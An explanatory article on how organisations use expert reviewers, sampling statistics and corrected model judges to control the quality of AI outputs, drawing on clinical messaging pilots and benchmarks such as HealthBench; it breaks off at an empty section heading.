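# Expert Review and Academic Collaboration in AI Quality Control

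## How an expert feedback loop works

An expert feedback loop is a cycle for controlling the quality of an AI system's outputs. Expert reviewers, who have professional knowledge of a field, judge and correct some of the outputs. Developers use the corrections to change the system, then test whether the change helped. Organisations in medicine, law, education and customer service run such loops because a layperson often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of AI answers to research questions, includes a question about testing a microphone array before it goes into service. The expert judged the answer accurate but incomplete, and a reader unfamiliar with the work could have confirmed every sentence without noticing that anything was missing.

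A clinic can use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. When a patient writes that her ankle is still swollen, the model drafts an answer, and a nurse or doctor sends it, edits it or throws it away. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of such a tool at Ohio State University's medical center, which began in September 2023 with six primary-care clinicians. The pilot used GPT-3.5, now long out of date, so it is a better guide to how a team organises the work than to how good the drafts are today.

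### When experts see the output

In clinics that use AI to draft replies to patient messages, a member of staff reads every draft before it reaches the patient. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff at UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports similarly low use in live pilots, where staff edited nearly every draft before sending it. Reading drafts in advance protects the patient but is a weaker way to learn about the system, because a busy nurse can delete a bad draft without noting what was wrong with it. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, reviewers short of time may also accept fluent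 text that is wrong, and omissions are harder to notice than visible mistakes.

The clinic can also have experts read a sample of the drafts afterwards, without time pressure. This is too late to help those patients, but it lets the clinic estimate how often the system makes mistakes and find failures nobody had thought of.

Before any patient's reply depends on a new version, developers test it on a reference set (also called a gold set), a fixed collection of cases with expert-approved verdicts or answers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that such tests take place in controlled conditions and miss much of what happens in real use. A system may also respond differently to the same input on different occasions. So when reviewers find a new failure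 in the sample of live drafts, the clinic adds a case like it to the reference set.

### Choosing, judging and correcting outputs

The loop starts with choosing which drafts to review. A random sample gives every draft the same chance of selection, so its error rate estimates the rate for all drafts. A targeted sample, such as drafts that an automatic check has flagged, finds failures faster but overstates how common they are. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, ran an automatic check on 1,570 messages from Stanford Health Care and then gave a physician 100 of them, half chosen because the check had flagged an error. The physician found errors in 57. That 57% can't be taken as the error rate for all of Stanford's drafts, because the basic version of the check had flagged only about a fifth of the 1,570.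 *AI Evals*, a practical guide to testing AI products on hamel.dev, recommends keeping some random cases in every batch, since a targeted search favours problems that people already know how to find.

Next, the expert gives a verdict. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* recommends a plain pass or fail, with a written critique detailed enough for a new employee to follow. It argues that nobody knows what separates a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale, and that a forced choice makes experts spell out what they want. This advice draws on the consulting work of people who sell a course on the method. A single verdict can also hide mixed quality. When two Ohio State physicians recorded strengths and weaknesses separately for 201 drafts, they found both in 46% of them. The expert may also rewrite the draft, and the new version can later serve as a reference answer.

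Reviewers usually work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points, for grading outputs. The clinic's rubric might ask whether the draft answers the patient's question, whether it agrees with the plan from the last visit, and whether it tells a patient with chest pain to seek urgent care. If a rubric is written too early, reviewers can miss problems it doesn't cover. People also change their standards as they see more outputs, which researchers call criteria drift. For both reasons, the consultants at hamel.dev advise taking free-form notes on a first batch of outputs before writing the rubric.

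Experts cannot read everything, so many organisations add a model judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, usually with the rubric in its instructions. The judge can grade thousands of drafts a day, but somebody has to compare its grades with experts' grades on the same cases. At Stanford, a judge given only the draft and the patient's details chose exactly the same error labels as the physician for 33 of 100 messages. When the researchers also gave it up to five similar past messages with the clinicians' real replies, it matched the physician on 50.

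### Measuring and settling disagreement

Two experts who read the same draft will sometimes disagree. Inter-rater agreement is how often they give the same verdict, and the raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two nurses each review the same 100 drafts:

| | Nurse B passes | Nurse B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Nurse A fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

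They agree on 85 drafts. But both pass nearly everything, and two people who did that at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two nurses would agree if each kept her own pass rate but ignored what the draft contained. It is the probability that both pass a draft plus the probability that both fail it, which is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13, or about 0.78. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 with the unrounded figures. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

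The low figure reflects how little the nurses agree on what a bad draft is. At least one nurse failed 20 drafts, but both failed only five of those. Had the nurses passed about half the drafts and still agreed on 85, kappa would have been about 0.70. Because kappa depends on how common failures are, a clinic should report the raw counts beside it. The two Ohio State physicians built their list of criteria together on the first half of the drafts, then coded the rest separately. Their kappas were 0.55 for general messages and 0.59 for clerical ones, which Lee and colleagues call moderate.

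Adjudication means settling a disagreement, usually through a third expert or a panel. The Ohio State pair talked through their differences. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a more elaborate process at Meta, for AI agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. A human reviewer and a model judge label each sampled conversation independently. The label stands if they agree; otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides. Top annotators audit a sample of those decisions. The first reviewer doesn't see the judge's verdict, to avoid anchoring, in which a suggestion seen first influences the judgement that follows.

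The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If the reviewer made a mistake, the label changes. If the rubric is vague, somebody rewrites it and reviewers recheck the affected cases. Or the model judge may be at fault. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Luo and Gao note that reviewers' consistency can fall while their labels improve, for instance when reviewers who used to mark almost nothing as a failure begin to catch failures.

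### Recording errors and changing the system

Corrections are of little use until someone sorts them. The Stanford team started with a list of errors drawn up by physicians and researchers, had a language model review 1,000 messages and propose additions, and then had a physician prune and reorganise the result. The final list has 59 error types in five domains, such as clinical reasoning and communication quality. A team can also fix its categories in advance, which makes results easier to compare but makes unexpected kinds of error harder to record. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a plan for a study of AI-written discharge documents, sets out seven categories, including factual errors, omissions and hallucinations (statements with no support in the source documents).

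Severity needs its own column because the most common error is often not the most dangerous. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians reviewed 356 notes that an AI system had written from recorded visits. They found omissions in 18% and judged most errors low in risk, but 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. A third useful entry is who can fix the problem. Meta's reviewers separate model failures from cases where the business didn't supply the necessary information. If the clinic has never written down its policy on repeat prescriptions, improving the model won't make it answer questions about that policy correctly.

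A correction can then go to one or more of five places:

- Into the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every message; UCHealth's team revised theirs to ask for concise replies and to include the clinician's assessment and plan from the last visit.
- Into the knowledge base, the collection of documents from which the system looks up facts, where the clinic can add a missing policy or replace an old one.
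- Into the reference set, where the corrected case becomes a permanent test; *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that one expert session can yield several such cases.
- Into the model judge, whose instructions can include the experts' verdicts and critiques as examples.
- Into the model weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, by further training on the experts' corrected replies or choices.

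In learning from human preferences, a model is trained on reviewers' choices. A reviewer sees two draft replies to the same message and picks the better one, and the drafts and the recorded choice form a preference pair. In the classic method, developers collect many pairs, train a second model to predict which draft reviewers would choose, and adjust the assistant's weights so that its drafts score higher with that second model. Other methods train on the pairs directly. Model judges can also supply the score, and Thomson Reuters relied heavily on them at this stage of training its legal-research model, according to *Thomson* (2026). Choosing between two drafts takes an expert less effort than rewriting a reply, but it provides less information, since the better draft may still be wrong.

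Many organisations rent their models and can reach only some of these places. The Ohio State clinicians used a tool from Epic, their records vendor. They read between 30 and 200 drafts a round, over five rounds for general messages and four for clerical ones. They met with analysts to discuss tone, information and helpfulness, and used what they learned to revise the prompt. Later rounds brought little perceived improvement. One likely reason is that privacy concerns, cost and technical limits kept most of the patient's record from the model, and better instructions could not supply the missing facts.

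### Testing the change

Fixing one fault can cause another. For example, a prompt that asks for shorter replies may also remove warnings about side effects. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore requires a new version to pass regression checks on every component of the system. A regression is the loss of something the old version did well. Before relying on these checks, a team has to test whether they raise false alarms when nothing has changed and how large a regression must be for them to catch it.

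The final test should include only cases that nobody used while adjusting the prompt or the judge. Otherwise the team may only have tuned the system to those cases. The reference set also becomes outdated as the clinic's policies and patients change, so the team has to add adjudicated cases from recent traffic or replace old cases with them.

Then the loop begins again; the consultants at hamel.dev typically see review cycles of two to four weeks. Without a comparison with experts, serious failures can go unnoticed. Meta had used its panel of model judges for more than a year before anyone measured it against audited labels from live traffic. On one central task, spotting failures that were the agent's own fault, the panel did no better than chance, although every component had looked acceptable when tested alone. The loop can also end with a decision not to use the tool. Two of the Ohio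 State physicians left the pilot early, and the rest voted unanimously against adopting the tool because checking and editing the drafts added to their mental load.

### Who takes part

In-house specialists know the patients, the policies and the unwritten rules. The consultants at hamel.dev recommend having one such person set the standard for the whole product, and they are sceptical of sending the work to outside labelling firms. The risk is that one person's blind spots become the system's. NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook for its AI risk management framework, calls for assessment by internal experts who did not help build the system or by independent assessors. NIST is now revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards.

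Hired panels provide an outside view, along with reviewers and specialists that a clinic may lack, but their members first have to learn the local rules. Reviewers' expertise can matter more than who employs them. For example, AnkiHub, which makes medical study material, hired fourth-year medical students to review its system.

Academic partners bring research methods and usually an interest in publishing. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes one such collaboration, in which a researcher joined a university team for 12 weeks while it built a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. The teaching specialists helped write the criteria and supplied example conversations. They also tired of repetitive tasks, and some worried about what would happen to their knowledge once it was in the training data.

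### What each kind of evidence can prove

Research on these loops includes statistical theory and agreement studies. Researchers can use statistical theory to prove how precise an error rate from a given number of reviews will be, provided that the sampling is random and the verdicts are sound, but they cannot use it to check whether the verdicts are sound. In agreement studies, several experts, or experts and a model judge, grade the same outputs. These studies measure consistency, so two reviewers who share a misconception can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

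Controlled experiments assign people or system versions to different conditions, ideally at random, so that a difference in results has one probable cause. They give the best evidence that a change works, but they often test volunteers on short tasks, in conditions very different from those of a nurse working through a full inbox.

Reports from live systems cover the full workload but lack a clean comparison. At Meta, the judges and the human reviewers both improved over four and a half months, but the company also revised its guidelines, released new judges, trained reviewers and changed the audit sample during that time, and Luo and Gao accept that they cannot separate the effects. Surveys record what people believe or are willing to report. At UCHealth, 11 of the 12 nurses agreed that they could reply more quickly with the drafts, but their agreement does not measure their speed. Case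 reports of academic partnerships can show that an arrangement is possible and how it ran in one place. Since the partners usually write these reports themselves, and can choose not to, published successes are a poor guide to how often such partnerships succeed.

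## How many outputs experts need to review

If a clinic sends 10,000 AI-drafted replies a month, its experts can review only a small sample afterwards and must infer the quality of the rest. They can use sampling theory to work out how many to review. Two hundred reviews are enough to estimate the pass rate roughly, but even thousands may not be enough to show that a dangerous error is very rare.

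### The margin of error on a pass rate

Suppose experts review n drafts, chosen at random, and pass a share p of them. The sample's pass rate will differ somewhat from the rate for all the drafts, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. If the experts pass 144 of 200 drafts, the pass rate p is 0.72 and the standard error is 0.032, so the clinic can report a pass rate of 72%, plus or minus 6.2 percentage points.

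Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews, so a margin of 3.1 points needs 800. The total number of drafts hardly affects the margin as long as the sample is a small share of them. Two hundred reviews give almost the same margin for a clinic with 10,000 drafts as for a hospital group with a million. A rule such as "review 2% of everything" therefore gives a small practice too few reviews. With 1,000 drafts, 2% is 20 reviews, and if half of those pass, the true pass rate could be between about 30% and 70%. That range is a Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends for small samples, where the simple formula is unreliable.

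Showing that a change helped takes more reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 72% to 77%, the clinic needs about 1,200 reviews of each version if the two versions answer different messages. It needs fewer if both answer the same messages, because a hard message then lowers both scores. A small comparison can easily favor the wrong version. Arawjo had a small model sort 120 support tickets under each of eight prompts, then simulated tests that used only 20 of the tickets. The prompt with the best score in those tests was an inferior one 43% of the time.

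### Rare failures

If one draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, the chance that a random sample of 200 drafts includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, experts would have to review about 3,000 drafts.

When experts find no failures in n random reviews, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). After 300 clean reviews, the limit is about 1%, so a clinic with 10,000 drafts a month could still be sending nearly 100 bad ones each month. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, and finds that a 1% limit requires 299 clean trials.

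Measuring a rare failure takes more reviews than ruling out a common one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of labelled outputs needed for a given relative precision grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. To estimate a rate of 1% to within half its value, a clinic needs about 1,500 reviews, and a rate of 0.1% requires about 15,000. Comparing two versions is harder still. By Kaur's calculation, finding no failures in 520 prompts is only about 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it gives little support to a developer's claim that an update has halved the rate from 0.1%.

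Instead of adding reviews, a clinic can count a broader class of failure, such as every draft that omits necessary urgent-care advice, whether or not the patient was harmed. The broader failure is more common, so fewer reviews are needed to measure it. Experts can also write test messages that a faulty system would probably get wrong and a sound one would probably get right. In Kaur's illustration, the unsafe system fails such a test 90% of the time and the acceptable one 10%. Running that test once provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would if the systems' failure rates on those prompts were 0.1% and 0.05%. Such tests reveal a weakness but do not show how often real patients encounter it.

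### Reviewing risky cases more often

A clinic that targets risky messages can still get an undistorted failure rate if it knows each draft's chance of selection.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 drafts answer messages about symptoms that could be serious, and the other 9,000 are routine. Experts review 100 drafts from each group and find 20 failures in the serious group and 2 in the routine group. The raw failure rate is 22 out of 200, or 11%, but a serious draft had a 1 in 10 chance of selection and a routine one a 1 in 90 chance. Each reviewed draft should therefore count for one divided by its selection probability, so a serious draft counts for 10 drafts and a routine one for 90. The estimated number of failures is 20 × 10 + 2 × 90 = 380, or 3.8% of all drafts.

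A simple random sample of 200 drafts would have found seven or eight failures on average, not 22. But it would have estimated the overall failure rate just as precisely, with a margin of about 2.6 percentage points either way, because each routine failure in the clinic's sample counts as 90. Reviewing 50 serious and 150 routine drafts would reduce the margin to 2.3 points. The clinic has to decide whether it mainly wants failures to learn from or a precise rate.

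*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at Pinterest that estimates what share of users' views go to posts that break the site's rules. Each day the system samples posts, favoring those with more views and higher risk scores from the company's safety models. It adds a small constant to the risk score so that every post has some chance of being chosen, since weighting the results afterward cannot make up for posts that could never be chosen. Over a year, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

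The gain disappears if the sampling favours risky posts too heavily. In the Pinterest team's simulation, sampling by views multiplied by the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but using the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. When the system rarely picks low-scoring posts, a single violation found among them gets a very large weight and distorts the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which covers tests that models almost always pass, concentrates sampling where failures cluster but includes some ordinary random cases to limit the weights.

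Reviewers can group a system's outputs by its stated confidence, even when that confidence is badly overstated. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of 200 answers to a benchmark on which GPT-5.5 was right 80.5% of the time. When they sampled each confidence group in proportion to its size, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a random sample of 200. Taking equal numbers from every group raised the typical error to 4.6 points because most of the answers were in a few large groups.

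### Combining experts with a model judge

A model judge can grade all 10,000 drafts, but its pass rate may be wrong by an unknown amount. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses a small set of expert verdicts to measure that error and remove it:

1. The judge grades a large number of drafts.
2. Experts grade a random sample from the same pool, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge grades those drafts too.
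3. The clinic calculates how much more often the judge passes drafts than the experts do on that sample.
4. It subtracts this average error from the judge's pass rate on the large set.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the mathematics for pass/fail verdicts. In simpler notation, it is:

corrected pass rate = J − D

variance = J × (1 − J) / n + (d − D²) / m

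Here

- n is the number of drafts that only the judge grades;
- m is the number that both the judge and the experts grade;
- J is the share of the n drafts that the judge passes;
- D is the judge's average error, the share of the m drafts that only the judge passes minus the share that only the expert passes;
- d is the share of the m drafts on which judge and expert disagree.

The standard error is the square root of the variance. The first part of the variance reflects the limited number of judge-only drafts, and the second reflects uncertainty about the judge's error.

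Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 drafts. Experts review a further 200, drawn at random from the same month, with these results:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 138 | 24 | 162 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The judge's average error D is (24 − 6) / 200, or 0.09, so it overstates the pass rate by 9 points, and the corrected pass rate is 80% − 9% = 71%. The judge and the experts disagree on 30 of 200 drafts, so d is 0.15. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000 + (0.15 − 0.0081) / 200, which is about 0.000016 + 0.00071. Its square root is 0.027, and the margin of error is 5.3 points. The experts' 200 verdicts alone give 72%, with a margin of error of 6.2 points.

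The judge therefore makes the estimate about as precise as 280 expert reviews would. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 shared drafts, so having the judge grade another 100,000 would barely help. The judge is more useful when its errors vary less from draft to draft. If it scores every draft exactly one point too high on a ten-point scale, D removes the whole error, whereas a judge whose scores are right on average but scattered adds little. In *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025) found that training a model to make its errors less variable, rather than smaller as is usual, cut the variance of the corrected estimate by 22% to 42%. They used some of the human labels for training and the rest for the correction. On a set of wine reviews, this needed about half as many labels as averaging the human ratings alone.

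Statisticians also have a tuned version, which controls how far the estimate relies on the judge:

tuned pass rate = E + λ × (J − K)

E is the experts' pass rate on the m shared drafts, K is the judge's pass rate on those same drafts, and λ (lambda) is a weight. With λ at 0 the result is E, and with λ at 1 it is the corrected rate above. The best λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the experts'. In the example, the best λ is about 0.68, which gives a pass rate of 71.3%, give or take 5.0 points.

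An older method, from medical screening, uses the shared drafts to estimate how often the judge passes good drafts and bad ones, then uses those rates to correct the judge's overall pass rate. Applied to the same table, it gives 70%, plus or minus roughly 8.5 points. That is less precise than ignoring the judge, because the method never uses the experts' pass rate. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as this older method.

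### When a judge is worth adding

Recent papers seem to disagree about whether a judge saves expert time, largely because they use different methods. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge with a system it graded on a text benchmark. Even with unlimited free grades and an ideal mix of correct and incorrect examples, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairings. On a benchmark with images, no pairing reduced it. But they corrected the judge with the screening method, so their result doesn't show that the tuned method would have failed as often.

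The tuned method still needs a judge with something to contribute. The relevant measure is the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', written ρ². It is 0 when the judge's verdict gives no help in predicting the expert's and 1 when it predicts it perfectly. With m expert reviews out of N graded drafts, the number of expert-only reviews that would give the same precision is

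effective sample = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

In the worked example, ρ² is 0.37, so 200 expert reviews give an effective sample of about 313. In Arawjo's simulations, the judge becomes useful near that value. The effective sample is about 1.5 times the real one at a ρ² of 0.4 and about 2.3 times at 0.6. Arawjo advises against using the judge at all below 0.2. For pass/fail verdicts, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6.

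Chen and colleagues' test on real data fits this rule. They took people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, revealed 10% of them, and had two model judges predict the rest. Without correction, the judges' predictions gave confidence intervals that in several cases never contained the true result. The tuned method gave valid intervals 27 to 30 points wide, but the 41 to 49 human choices in each sample would have given intervals no wider than about 26 points on their own. The judges were weak, with a ρ² of around 0.2 or less, and correcting them prevented misleading intervals without adding precision.

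Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the calculation round to answer the practical question of how many human reviews a study needs. If n* is the number of reviews that would be enough without a judge, the number needed with one is

m = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²))

The table gives the results when 200 expert reviews would be enough without a judge.

| Squared correlation (ρ²) | Expert reviews needed, 2,000 drafts graded | Expert reviews needed, 10,000 drafts graded | Lower limit, however many the judge grades |
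|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 164 | 161 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 125 | 121 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 86 | 81 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 41 | 40 |

The lower limit is n* × (1 − ρ²), so improving the judge saves far more expert labels than having it grade more outputs. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found the same levelling off in tests of shopping search results at Amazon. Adding 60,000 model-graded queries to 30 human labels reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human labels alone would give. The grading cost $946, but 3,000 graded queries would have done nearly as well. In a live trial, the method ranked three versions of a search system using 100 human labels, and a later experiment on customers confirmed the order. The judge's uncorrected grades had not separated the versions. One correct ranking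 is modest evidence, however, because three versions can be ranked in only six ways.

Model judges don't always help. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared them with workers' ratings of AI responses, and the best judge explained 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Adding the judges gave no consistent gain over the human ratings alone and widened the confidence intervals at every sample size. Kim's formula would have predicted a saving of less than a tenth of the human ratings, and estimating the correction could easily cancel that.

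When a judge is reliable on some topics and poor on others, it makes sense to have experts review more outputs from the topics it handles badly. Kim calculates that this reduces the number of reviews needed by up to 12.9% in favourable cases but barely 2% in more typical ones. A bad split increases the number by more, and in one example it took 195 badly placed reviews to match the precision of 94 well-placed ones.

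### Where the theory can fail

All these formulas treat the expert's verdict as the truth. Prediction-powered inference moves the judge's pass rate towards the experts' rate, even if the experts are wrong. If the clinic's reviewers miss a quarter of the bad drafts, the true failure rate in the example is about 37%, not 28%, and a thousand more reviews by the same people would only make the wrong number look more certain. Kim accepts that the method does not correct for unreliable reviewers, and experts often disagree considerably with one another. False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Dobi and colleagues point out that if one post in 1,000 breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags one acceptable post in 1,000, about half the flagged posts are acceptable. The same holds for human reviewers, so a second expert should check every apparent rare failure, since there will be few of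 them.

The sample must also be random, or at least have known selection probabilities. A sample of drafts that nurses chose to report, or that were easy to export, does not qualify. Kim's version of the estimator still works if the clinic deliberately reviews risky drafts more often. It starts with the judge's grade for every draft. For each reviewed draft, it then adds the difference between the expert's grade and the judge's, divided by that draft's selection probability. The reviews should also be roughly independent. Three hundred clean drafts written for ten patients provide much weaker evidence about rare failures than 300 clean drafts for 300 patients.

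The correction, like a final test, should use only fresh cases, because it will be too small if somebody has tuned the judge on those 200 reviews. Arawjo says that even looking informally at the disagreements and then making a small change to the prompt breaks this rule. The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In a constructed example, Arawjo compared two versions of a writing assistant using a judge that favoured long answers but had seemed to agree closely with people. The judge scored the plainer version 0.08 points lower out of 25, but after correction with 15 human scores per version, the plainer version was 1.43 points ahead.

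The correction works only if the judge stays the same after its error is measured. Suppose the provider updates the judge's model without notice, and the new one passes 85% of the drafts. A clinic that still subtracts last month's 9 points will report an improvement to 76%, even though the drafts are no better. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes regularly giving the judge a fixed set of cases with human verdicts. Changes in the clinic's system don't affect these cases, so if the judge's scores on them shift, the judge has changed. In tests, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 60 of 60 runs with a real version change, and in 110 of 120 runs where Li made the judge's instructions stricter.

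Li also found that repeating a standard significance test after every new result, a common way to monitor a judge, raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed. A test with a 5% error rate keeps that rate only if it is run once. Li's method works like a gambler betting at fair odds that something has changed. If nothing has, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows twentyfold is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks.

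The fixed cases cannot reveal every problem. *PromptOps* (2026) shows that a judge can start to agree less with people even when its model and instructions stay the same, because the cases it grades have changed. If the clinic starts treating children, a judge that was accurate on messages from adults may be poor on messages from parents. Only new expert reviews of current drafts would reveal this, so a clinic needs to collect a new random sample in each round as well as keep part of its reference set frozen.

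### Planning the first rounds

A clinic can start with 200 random reviews and no judge. Whatever the pass rate, the margin of error will be no more than 7 percentage points, and if a judge later grades the same drafts, the clinic gets a first estimate of ρ². It should plan on a lower figure than that estimate. If the pilot suggests 0.7 and the truth is 0.4, the 65 reviews in the table give the precision of about 106 reviews without a judge, not 200. Choosing the pilot cases carefully can reduce the number of labels needed to assess the judge. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects outputs for people to label so that the judge agrees with other models on them about as often as it does overall. This needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection to measure how reliable a judge was. Because the selection isn't random, the clinic should not also use those labels to estimate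 the system's pass rate.

Whether a judge pays for itself depends on the price of expert time. At three minutes a draft, 200 reviews take ten hours. A judge with a ρ² of 0.4 would save about 75 reviews, or less than four hours a round, which may not justify the work of building and checking it. Unell and colleagues cite rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, and at $500 an hour the same judge would save nearly $1,900 a round.

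Some of the time saved can go to risky cases, provided that the clinic records each draft's chance of selection. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a live system that writes explanations for recommendations, in which people review about 300 explanations a week. The sample covers each of the LLM judge's possible decisions and favours newer items. During a large trial, the judge's agreement scores stayed within the range of the human raters' scores, but the reviewers repeatedly found kinds of failure that those scores had not revealed.

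Sampling cannot protect patients from a failure that is both very rare and very serious. If the clinic could not accept one missed heart attack in 10,000 drafts, it would need to review about 30,000 drafts and find no missed heart attacks to rule out that rate. A clinician should therefore keep reading every draft about chest pain before it is sent.

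## How far experts agree, and whether a model can stand in for them

The formulas for sampling outputs and correcting a model judge are only as reliable as the experts' verdicts. A clinic needs to know how closely its experts agree before it can say what its 200 reviews measured, and how closely a model agrees with them before it lets the model do some of the reviewing. Agreement studies address both questions.

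### HealthBench and its grader

One large collection of expert verdicts comes from HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions that OpenAI built with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries and released in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of its 5,000 conversations were generated automatically, others came from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the answers, and each conversation has its own rubric.

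Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, gives the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to ask her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A model grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, one at a time. The score is the net points divided by the total positive points available, here 22. An answer that ignores her fear of needles and invents a clinical detail, but has no other faults, earns 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 points, a score of 0.36.

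OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 as the grader and checked it against physicians. The model agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709, a score between 0 and 1 that gives equal weight to the criteria that physicians marked as met and the smaller number they marked as unmet. Physicians compared with other physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the topic. The human standard that the grader met was therefore low, and no grader can match both physicians when they disagree on a criterion.

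OpenAI also had physicians write answers. Those who worked without AI scored 0.13. Those who started from drafts by OpenAI's September 2024 models improved on the drafts and scored 0.31. Those who started from drafts by its April 2025 models scored 0.48, while the drafts alone scored 0.49, so the physicians' editing no longer raised the rubric score.

A score of 0.13 is a poor measure of what doctors know. OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, and 39% of the criteria concern completeness, which probably favours long answers. Physicians also scored low on *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria for each case, where other physicians did the grading instead of a model. Physicians answered 285 of the cases and met 10 criteria on average. Experts asked for criteria list everything a careful colleague might include,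 but they leave most of it out of their own answers. A clinic that required its drafts to meet every criterion would also fail most of its own doctors. Zheng and colleagues chose 10 criteria as the point at which an answer starts to earn credit because that was the physicians' average.

OpenAI has since released a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third of its examples come from doctors deliberately trying to find weaknesses in the models. At its release in April 2026, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model inside OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI made both the test and the leading models. Researchers at NYU Langone Health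 and the University of Texas at Austin ran a separate comparison on 500 items from the original HealthBench, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100, while two specialised clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, scored 62.6 and 61.3.

In June 2026, OpenAI had a panel of physicians compare answers from GPT-5.5 Instant with answers by other physicians. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, the panel rated the model's answers higher on accuracy, communication and completeness across 3,500 responses, but OpenAI has not published the data.

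### Where physicians disagree

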